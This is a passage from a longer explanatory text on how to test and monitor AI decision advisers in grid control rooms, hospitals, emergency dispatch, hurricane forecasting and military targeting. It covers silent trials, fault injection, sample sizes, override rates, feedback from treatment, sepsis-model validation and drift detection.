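A retrospective test should give the adviser only the data it would have had at the moment of decision. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 14:00, the laboratory returns the lactate result at 15:10, and the hospital files it under 14:00. If the test selects data by sample time, a prediction for 14:30 will use a result that nobody had yet.

The Eastmoor case has the same problem. When the data link recovers, the substation may upload the readings it stored during the outage, making the archive look complete. An adviser replayed on that archive would use the true 18:11 load and recommend the right switching action, although on the night it had only the 18:02 figure. To prevent this, the archive needs to record both when the meter measured each value and when that value reached the adviser. If somebody later corrected a value, the archive also needs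 the original.

Past outcomes depend partly on what operators did. If an engineer prevented an overload, the record contains no overload, and an adviser that predicted one will appear wrong. Grid analysts can simulate what would have happened without the engineer's action, but doctors usually have no such simulator for a patient.

*TRIAGE* warns that tests on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in use, where people work under time pressure with incomplete information.

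### Running the adviser in silence

In a silent trial, the adviser runs on live data but operators don't see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using this stage to check which data are missing, how the data change over time, how long the adviser takes to produce output and how often it would raise an alert. The developers should not change the model during the trial, or the results will mix different versions of the adviser. The organisation can also record what operators decide without the adviser's help, as a baseline for the later stages.

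The trial has to last long enough to include difficult periods. A calm month would show little about how well the Eastmoor adviser performs in a storm. The team also has to agree beforehand what to do if the hidden output indicates a serious danger that the operators seem to have missed. Telling them could prevent harm, but their decision in that case would no longer count as unaided.

A review led by Adelaide University found no clear guidelines for silent trials of medical AI, and large differences in how researchers run them and what they measure (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). A supplier's statement that its adviser has passed a silent trial is therefore weak evidence until it explains how long the trial lasted, what it measured and what would have counted as failure. A hospital also needs results from its own wards. McCradden,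 London and colleagues describe the lack of local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap in current practice (*Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025).

### Deleting, delaying and corrupting inputs

In a fault-injection test, engineers take cases with a known right answer, damage the inputs on purpose and count how often the advice becomes wrong. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* asks researchers to document such tests, for example with scans distorted by metal implants, before a system moves beyond silent evaluation.

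The faults have to follow realistic patterns. If the Eastmoor substation sends 12 readings and the test deletes each one independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that all 12 disappear together is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. The test will almost certainly never include a complete loss of data from the substation, but in a real outage all 12 readings disappear at once, probably during a storm. A better method is to copy the gaps from the log of a real outage into complete data from another storm. Engineers can simulate delays by holding back everything that passes through one data link. To corrupt inputs, they can give two meters the same scaling fault or swap the names of two lines.

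Records of past errors are another source of test cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies, one of which examined the errors of a Danish model that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers. A dispatch centre could write test calls with each of these features.

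Some of the faults should be visible to the operator and others hidden. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of thumb that grid operators use to judge their displays. Operators check whether a line that shows zero flow is really disconnected, and whether the power entering a node equals the power leaving it. An experienced operator has a good chance of noticing a fault that breaks one of these rules, but two matching meter errors that leave the node in balance would pass the second check.

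The invented results below come from 200 simulated decisions for each fault.

| Fault in the Eastmoor reading | What the operator can see | Wrong recommendations | Caught by operators | Wrong advice that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | An empty field | 24 | 18 (75%) | 6 |
| Nine minutes old, with its original time stamp | The old time, if the operator looks | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 |
| Nine minutes old, with a new time stamp | Nothing unusual on the main screen | 30 | 3 (10%) | 27 |

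The operators caught 39 of the 84 wrong recommendations, or 46%, but this combined rate does not reflect how often they caught any one of the three faults. If the testers had left out the third fault, the rate would have been 67%. Training might help with the second fault, but the third needs independent evidence, such as the far-end reading.

Deleting inputs from complete cases shows how the software handles an empty field. Like masking, it doesn't show how the adviser performs on patients whose doctors chose not to order a test, so that evidence has to come from the silent trial.

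Testers should also restore the missing input partway through the test, because guidance that disappears and then returns can mislead an operator, as may have happened on Air France Flight 447.

### A grid engineer in a simulator

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, an early recommendation tool for contingency analysis. In contingency analysis, software works out what would happen to the power grid if any single line, transformer or generator failed, and operators then adjust the grid so that no such failure would overload the rest. ACAT uses a neural network and a correction algorithm to suggest those adjustments.

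One participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node grid in a replica control room, with and without ACAT's recommendations. The researchers measured how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and how far it remained outside its limits. They also recorded his heartbeat as a sign of mental load, gave him questionnaires on trust and workload, and interviewed him after each run.

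He was slower with the recommendations in four scenarios and faster in three, one of which he solved from memory. In five of the seven, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every part of the questionnaire. He said that interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problem without them. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name. It also often recommended cutting off customers. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing it.

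In the hardest scenario, the ordinary contingency analysis software failed to find a solution, so the operator had to rely on the written procedures, plus ACAT in one of the two runs. He brought the grid back within its limits, or very close to them, both times, but took 12.4 minutes with ACAT and 9.3 without. He did the ACAT run first, so he may have been slower only because the scenario was new.

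Another scenario shows why it is useful to record what operators do as well as what they plan. With ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution on the practice screen, then left out a step on the live one because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. The grid ended further outside its limits than in his run without ACAT.

The study had only one participant, so it can't show whether ACAT helps or harms operators in general. It did find problems that a test of the software alone would have missed, and the names at least should be easy to fix. The scenarios did not include planted data faults, so a control room that copies the method should add them. It should also run the scenarios under time pressure, because American operators must resolve the most serious limit violations within 15 minutes, according to Anderson and colleagues.

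### Limited live use and DECIDE-AI

The first live users should be a few trained operators at one site, working on decisions they can reverse and have time to check. A control room might begin with switching for planned maintenance. It should set an end date for the trial and name a person who can withdraw the adviser at once. Easy decisions with complete data reveal little about emergencies, so the organisation should widen the range of cases in stages and review the overrides after each stage.

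DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline on how to report this stage for medical advisers. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Among other things, it asks researchers to report:

- the version of the system, its inputs, and how it handles missing or low-quality data
- who used the system, what training they had and how it fitted into their work
- any changes to the system during the study, with dates and reasons
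- how often users followed the advice, and why they departed from it
- errors and malfunctions, with their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on patients
- how usable the system was and how users' performance changed as they learned it

According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the group behind the guideline left out users' trust because there is no generally accepted way to measure it. Its members also disagreed about whether researchers should modify a system during the evaluation, since changes make the results harder to interpret.

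The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* points out that reporting guidelines are not tools for designing a study or judging its quality. Researchers could report every item in the guideline for a study that was too small or too easy. If the adviser works from incomplete data, they should also report the results for each pattern of missing inputs.

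### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Few medical AI systems have reached the last stage. Of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

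*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give CPR (chest compressions) before the ambulance arrives. In the trial, a model processed the audio of calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

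The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests:

| Measure | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not arrests | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The trial compared 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model had raised its alert roughly 20 seconds earlier. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of calls without, also not a significant difference.

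Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and write that they should have given the dispatchers more training. But dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. A rough 95% confidence interval from the published counts runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so a useful benefit remains possible.

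The dispatchers also had reason to be cautious, because more than four in five alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Those extra ambulances would have been an increase of 2.7% across the whole service. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free.

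Dispatchers missed 22.5% of all cardiac arrests but less than 10% of those in the trial, which included only arrests the model had recognised. This suggests that the model also missed many of the arrests that dispatchers missed. The comparison is rough because the trial excluded some calls, such as those in which CPR had already begun. But the dispatcher and the model hear the same caller, and a caller who reports normal breathing can mislead both.

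The trial left out arrests for which the model gave no alert, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less attentive when no alert came. Dispatchers also couldn't tell whether the model was running, and it processed only 74.7% of calls because the servers were too small for the load. A silent trial at full call volume should find such a fault before anyone relies on the alerts.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

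A later trial had a more favourable but fragile result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres at times when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In a random half of these situations, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs or tied for worst.

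Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the adviser and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choice would have been correct in 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues had to impute some missing vital signs, and they report that changing only the random numbers used for the imputation could change whether the result was significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

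The groups were also uneven, possibly because dispatchers who got no advice tried again. Lee and colleagues rate this trial as at high risk of bias and the Danish trial as raising some concerns.

Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's highest-risk patient in 80.9% of situations when they saw the advice and 54.0% when they didn't. Following the advice every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. The display also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). A simulator trial could have shown beforehand that they made little use of the confidence rating.

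The comparison with Copenhagen suggests that advice may help more when the unaided decision is difficult. Swedish dispatchers without the adviser did only slightly better than chance, while Danish dispatchers without alerts already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in their trial. The Swedish decisions were also less urgent. The Swedish trial included only patients with a completed assessment form, so it didn't test how the adviser performs when a call ends before the nurse has asked all the questions.

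### How many cases a safety claim needs

Trials of this size can't establish that a dangerous failure is rare. If an adviser fails in a share *p* of independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough cases that an adviser with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

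0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The number required is approximately 3 / *p*, or 3,000 cases. Any failure during the test raises it. If a missing-input pattern occurs in 10% of cases, supporting the same claim about that pattern takes ten times as many cases in total.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failures seen | Cases needed | Total cases if the pattern occurs in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
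| Below 1 in 100 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

A ward that receives 50 recommendations a day would need 60 days to collect 3,000 cases and about 20 months to collect 30,000. Deleting inputs from complete cases is much quicker, but the results support claims only about artificial gaps. Limited live use provides even less evidence: 200 recommendations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%.

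The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 grid decisions come from 100 storms, with 30 decisions in each, and the correlation between failures in the same storm is 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 770 independent cases. If there were no failures, the test would support a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 260, rather than 1 in 1,000. Testing more storms would help more than taking more decisions from each.

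Testing operators for rare failures is slower still, since 3,000 scenarios of eight minutes take 400 hours. Simulator trials are better for measuring frequent events, such as how often operators catch planted errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a month, checking everything was the cheaper policy only if operators caught more than about 57% of errors. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to choose a policy. Narrowing it to three percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 1,000 planted errors.

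## Measuring performance and calibration in service

An AI adviser in service soon produces more evidence about its performance than most trials do, but that evidence is usable only if the organisation records each case in full. Even then it can be misleading, because operators act on the advice and so change the outcomes used to judge the advice.

### What to record for each case

| Item | What to store | In the Eastmoor case |
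|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each value, its source, when somebody measured it and when it reached the adviser | Eastmoor load, measured at 18:02 and used at 18:11 |
| Gaps | Which inputs were absent, stale or rejected, and what the software used instead | No telemetry since 18:02; last value carried forward |
| Version | The model, the imputation method and the alert threshold | Model 3.2, with settings from 1 May |
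| Advice | The recommendation or abstention, the stated confidence and the time it appeared | Switch out the second line; 94% confident; 18:11 |
| Action | What the operator did, when and why, and what evidence they consulted | Lowered a generator's output at 18:16, because the far-end reading contradicted the advice |
| Outcome | What happened, when it became known and how | Overload cleared at 18:21; a later simulation showed that the switch would have overloaded another line |

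Software can fill in the whole log except the operator's reason and, in some professions, the outcome. It should store the original response from each data source as well as the value the model used. In Allegheny County, that would have helped an overseer find the false zeros. The log also has to include cases in which the adviser gave no alert, or nobody can count the problems it missed. The log may later serve as legal evidence, which the next section covers.

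### Measures for each pattern of missing inputs

The table applies the main measures to an invented month of 1,000 recommendations, with the same error rates as in the earlier example.

| Measure | Complete inputs (900 cases) | An input missing (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: wrong recommendations out of all | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Calibration: average stated confidence, and share that was right | 97% stated, 98% right | 96% stated, 88% right |
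| Share of errors caught: wrong recommendations that operators overrode | 9 of 18 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Wrong overrides: right recommendations that operators overrode | 18 of 882 (2%) | 2 of 88 (2%) |
| Median time to decide | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The adviser is badly overconfident whenever an input is missing, but pooling all 1,000 cases makes it look perfectly calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 96.9% and 97.0% of its advice right. Decision time is also informative, because operators spend no longer on incomplete cases even though the advice in those cases is six times as likely to be wrong.

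One month is too short to measure the catch rate. Catching three of 12 errors is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%. The organisation can combine data from several months, as long as the adviser's version stays the same, or it can add planted errors.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Managers often watch the override rate because it needs no outcome data. It mixes two things, the adviser's accuracy and the operators' vigilance:

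override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where *e* is the adviser's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that operators catch and *f* is the share of right advice that they wrongly override. Two control rooms can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's error rate | 2% | 12% |
| Errors that operators catch | 90% | 15% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong advice followed, per 1,000 cases | 2 | 102 |

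Operators may rarely override an AI adviser because its advice is good and they check it carefully, or because they accept almost everything. To tell these apart, an overseer needs the outcomes, the results of tests with planted errors, or signs of real checking, such as whether the operator opened a second data source before accepting. A median decision time of three seconds would suggest that nobody is checking. Setting a target for the override rate, high or low, encourages operators to meet it without looking at the evidence.

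### How successful action spoils the measurement

Suppose an adviser correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Nurses treat all 100, which halves the risk, and 15 deteriorate. Because the observed rate is 15%, the adviser appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. More data would only make the analyst more certain of this wrong conclusion.

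Suppose a ward's alert threshold is a 20% risk of deterioration, and an analyst recalibrates the model so that patients who used to trigger alerts now score 15%. The alerts stop, and 30 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate, twice as many as before. The model now appears to underestimate the risk by half, and recalibrating it again brings the alerts back. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of COVID-19 models, uses the term "prediction paradox" for predictions that change behaviour and so invalidate themselves.

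Other measures suffer too. Suppose the ward has another 900 patients who get no alert, and 18 of them deteriorate.

| Measure | If nobody acts on the alerts | If nurses treat the 100 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Deteriorations that the adviser flagged | 30 of 48 (63%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Patients without an alert who stayed well | 882 of 900 (98%) | 882 of 900 (98%) |

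The last row doesn't change. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), shows that this holds in general if the adviser influences care only through its alerts. In its simulations, the model's accuracy never changed but the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, and the apparent share of correct alerts ended up about 65% below its true value. A hospital that relied on the apparent figure might abandon an effective adviser because its success had made its alerts look wrong.

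### Three remedies and their limits

A holdout group lets analysts measure the risk without the adviser's influence. The software withholds the alert for a random share of flagged patients, as in the Copenhagen dispatch trial, and analysts measure its accuracy on them. If the ward flags 100 patients a month and withholds one alert in ten, it needs ten months to collect 100 holdout patients. If 30 of them deteriorate, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 40%, which rules out 15%. But if nurses don't notice these patients without the alert, treatment would have protected 15 of the 30. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once clinicians rely on the adviser and its use is the standard of care.

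An analyst can instead estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − CE / P(alert)

where P(alert) is the share of patients flagged and CE is the adviser's effect on the overall event rate. In the example, the adviser lowered deteriorations from 48 to 33 per 1,000, so CE is −0.015. With 10% of patients flagged, the corrected figure is 0.15 + 0.015 / 0.10 = 30%, which is right.

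In practice nobody observes the 48. The analyst has to estimate CE from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works, and errors in the second number can greatly change the corrected figure. It is 22.5% if the analyst believes that treatment cuts the risk by a third rather than a half, and 45% if the analyst believes that it cuts the risk by two thirds. The estimate also assumes that the analyst has accounted for every reason why some patients get treatment and others don't, which no test can confirm. Ansari and colleagues tested their correction in simulations, and it covers only advisers that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas many deterioration models recalculate every few minutes.

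Adding treatment to the model as another input is simpler but can make its predictions worse. Doctors treat the patients who look sickest, so treatment correlates with bad outcomes in the data, and an ordinary model raises the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has made safer.

Intermediate outcomes are events that come sooner than the one that matters. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that overseers of a model that predicts 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. Using an intermediate outcome shortens the delay, but it removes the effect of treatment only if the event happens before treatment can work, such as a lactate result from a sample taken at the time of the alert. Even then, staff must take the sample from patients with and without alerts, or the measure will describe only those who already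 looked ill.

Counting deaths or other final outcomes across the ward avoids having to label individual cases, but it doesn't measure the adviser's accuracy. Deaths may stay level because staff ignore good advice or have no effective treatment. They may also fall for unrelated reasons, which was a difficulty in the before-and-after study of COMPOSER.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software used by many American hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported a far higher figure.

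At the alert threshold Michigan Medicine used, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before going live. It also said that they had picked a low threshold, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The threshold argument is weak. Fierce Healthcare reports that the hospital had adopted this threshold and that it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at this one, and the AUC doesn't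 depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is stronger, since local training became part of the next version.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a later study there found the original model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. The model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so part of its score reflected what doctors already suspected. This is the informative missingness that Agniel and colleagues found in laboratory tests. Because of it, a model can look accurate on a complete record yet give a doctor no new information.

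Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The study set the threshold at each site so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

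| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases found if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2 did better at every one. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. The fourth row shows the effect of missing data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no blood count. The last row, calculated from their figures, adds these patients back. No adviser could have given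 much warning of these cases, but a hospital that expects the model to find 60% of its sepsis cases will see it find fewer.

The researchers collected the data while version 2's alerts were live, which can bias the results in the opposite direction from the earlier example. Their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with signs of organ failure may count as septic and the alert as correct. Version 1 ran silently during the study, so this could inflate only version 2's measured performance. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so a case that both the doctor and the model missed would not count as a model error.

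Silent trials avoid both kinds of feedback. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but raised another measure, which gives more weight to the share of alerts that are correct, from 0.24 to 0.38.

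The unit of counting makes an even larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested version 2 silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning:

| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| One result per stay, using the highest score | 0.86 | 6 |
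| A separate result for each hour of the stay | 0.62 | 24 |
| Each hour, with alerts muted for eight hours after one fires | 0.53 | not reported |

Taking one result per stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, the researchers use the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so false alerts on earlier days are not counted. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting lowered the AUC to almost 0.5, probably because an early false alert silenced a later true one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, but a hospital that does so should measure how many true alerts it loses.

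The 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon. Tuttle and colleagues used an untuned model and compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Nearly three quarters of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so pooling all hours would have let the model score higher by rating new arrivals as higher risk. To compare one year with the next, a hospital has to use the same outcome definition, unit of counting and treatment of missing data for both.

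### Hurricane forecasts, where the outcome is public

Hurricane forecasters don't have the treatment problem, because their advice doesn't change the storm's path. They would have it if they judged forecasts by deaths, since people evacuate. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. Anyone can download the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970 from the NHC's *Forecast Verification* page.

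NHC forecasters first used AI models in live work in the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecast with the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's model. The table gives average position errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
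|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller at 72 hours, although the report describes its advantage there as slight. For wind speed, however, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at every interval in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic. Forecasters also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025. An organisation should therefore measure an adviser separately on each kind of decision.

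All models in the comparison are scored on the same forecasts, so none can improve its average by missing the hard ones. DeepMind's output was unavailable early in the season, so NHC left out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific for all models. An adviser that abstains on difficult cases should likewise be compared with operators only on the cases it answered, or its average will look too good.

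The 135 Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours came from at most 11 named storms, so they are far fewer than 135 independent tests. The most accurate of a dozen models in one season may also have been partly lucky. But DeepMind's lead has continued. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind was ahead of all other public models and NHC's own track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific. These figures are preliminary because NHC calculates the final ones after the season.

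NHC also allows for how hard the year was. It measures skill as

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

where the baseline is a simple forecast from past storms and the storm's recent behaviour. In 2025 the official Atlantic wind-speed error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, 37% above the average for the previous five years. The baseline's error rose by 40%, so skill went up slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Without the baseline, an analyst might have concluded that the forecasts were getting worse. A hospital could run a simple risk score beside its adviser for the same purpose.

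Forecasters also state the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Of 664 such Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the two-day forecasts were mostly well calibrated, but seven-day forecasts of 10–30% were too low.

Position errors were smaller when the US coast was under a watch or warning. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to extra observations, such as those from aircraft sent into the storm. At Eastmoor, by contrast, the emergency removed data.

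### Air strikes in Somalia, where the outcome is disputed

The outcomes of military targeting are neither quickly known nor agreed. In November 2026 Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in conflicts, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after AI entered US targeting in Somalia, and that he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. He dates Maven's arrival there to December 2017, relying on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

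It is easier to show that there is no evidence of a reduction than to show that Maven caused the rise. The US military classifies which strikes used Maven's software, so outsiders have to compare periods rather than assisted and unassisted strikes, and other things changed between those periods. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. If commanders then ordered twice as many strikes, civilian deaths would double even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. Harm per strike would be a better measure, but it also depends on where the strikes fell, what the targets were and how many deaths became known. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the results might not carry over to a place with stricter rules.

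Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the video had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review. Maven's detection would count as correct in a case record, because there was a vehicle, but whether the record showed that the advice led to a wrongful strike would depend on whose account was entered as the outcome.

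The armed forces could keep a complete case record even if it stayed secret. An inspector with clearance could then compare the harm from strikes made with and without AI, and count separately the claims of harm that the military had rejected.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in their relation to outcomes, that makes the adviser less accurate. Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model jumped at 24 American hospitals when the COVID-19 pandemic began, although cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A jump in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients may have been sicker, but it gives an overseer a reason to investigate without waiting for outcomes.

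A change in how often each input is missing is another early sign. If lactate is usually missing for 30% of patients and one week it is missing for 50%, the laboratory or the ordering rules may have changed.

A control chart shows whether a change is larger than chance would produce. Suppose an adviser normally flags 10% of the 400 patients a hospital sees each week. The standard deviation of the weekly share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points, and the usual limits, three standard deviations either side of 10%, are 5.5% and 14.5%. A sudden rise to 20% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week. A lasting rise to 12% would take about 16 weeks on average to cross it.

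A cumulative sum detects small changes sooner. Each week the software adds the amount by which the share exceeds 10.75%, or subtracts any shortfall, and keeps the total at or above zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 7.5 points. If the share rises to 12%, the total grows by about 1.25 points a week, so the alarm comes after about seven weeks.

These charts come from factories, where the data are more uniform than in hospitals. The treatment problem also affects a cumulative sum of prediction errors. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations by Feng and colleagues in which one such method became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. Charts of inputs and missing values avoid this problem, but they can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

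### Refitting the model

Chen and colleagues built their pancreatic cancer model on records from 2007 to 2017. They then refitted the model, estimating it again from 2018 and 2019 records, and compared the two versions on the 2020 group, which had 253 cancers.

| Method for missing inputs | C-index, original | C-index, refitted | Cancers in the top 2.5% by risk, original | Cancers in the top 2.5%, refitted |
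|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate submodels | 0.84 | 0.85 | 72 | 75 |
| Fixed chained equations | 0.81 | 0.83 | 68 | 78 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 47 | 61 |

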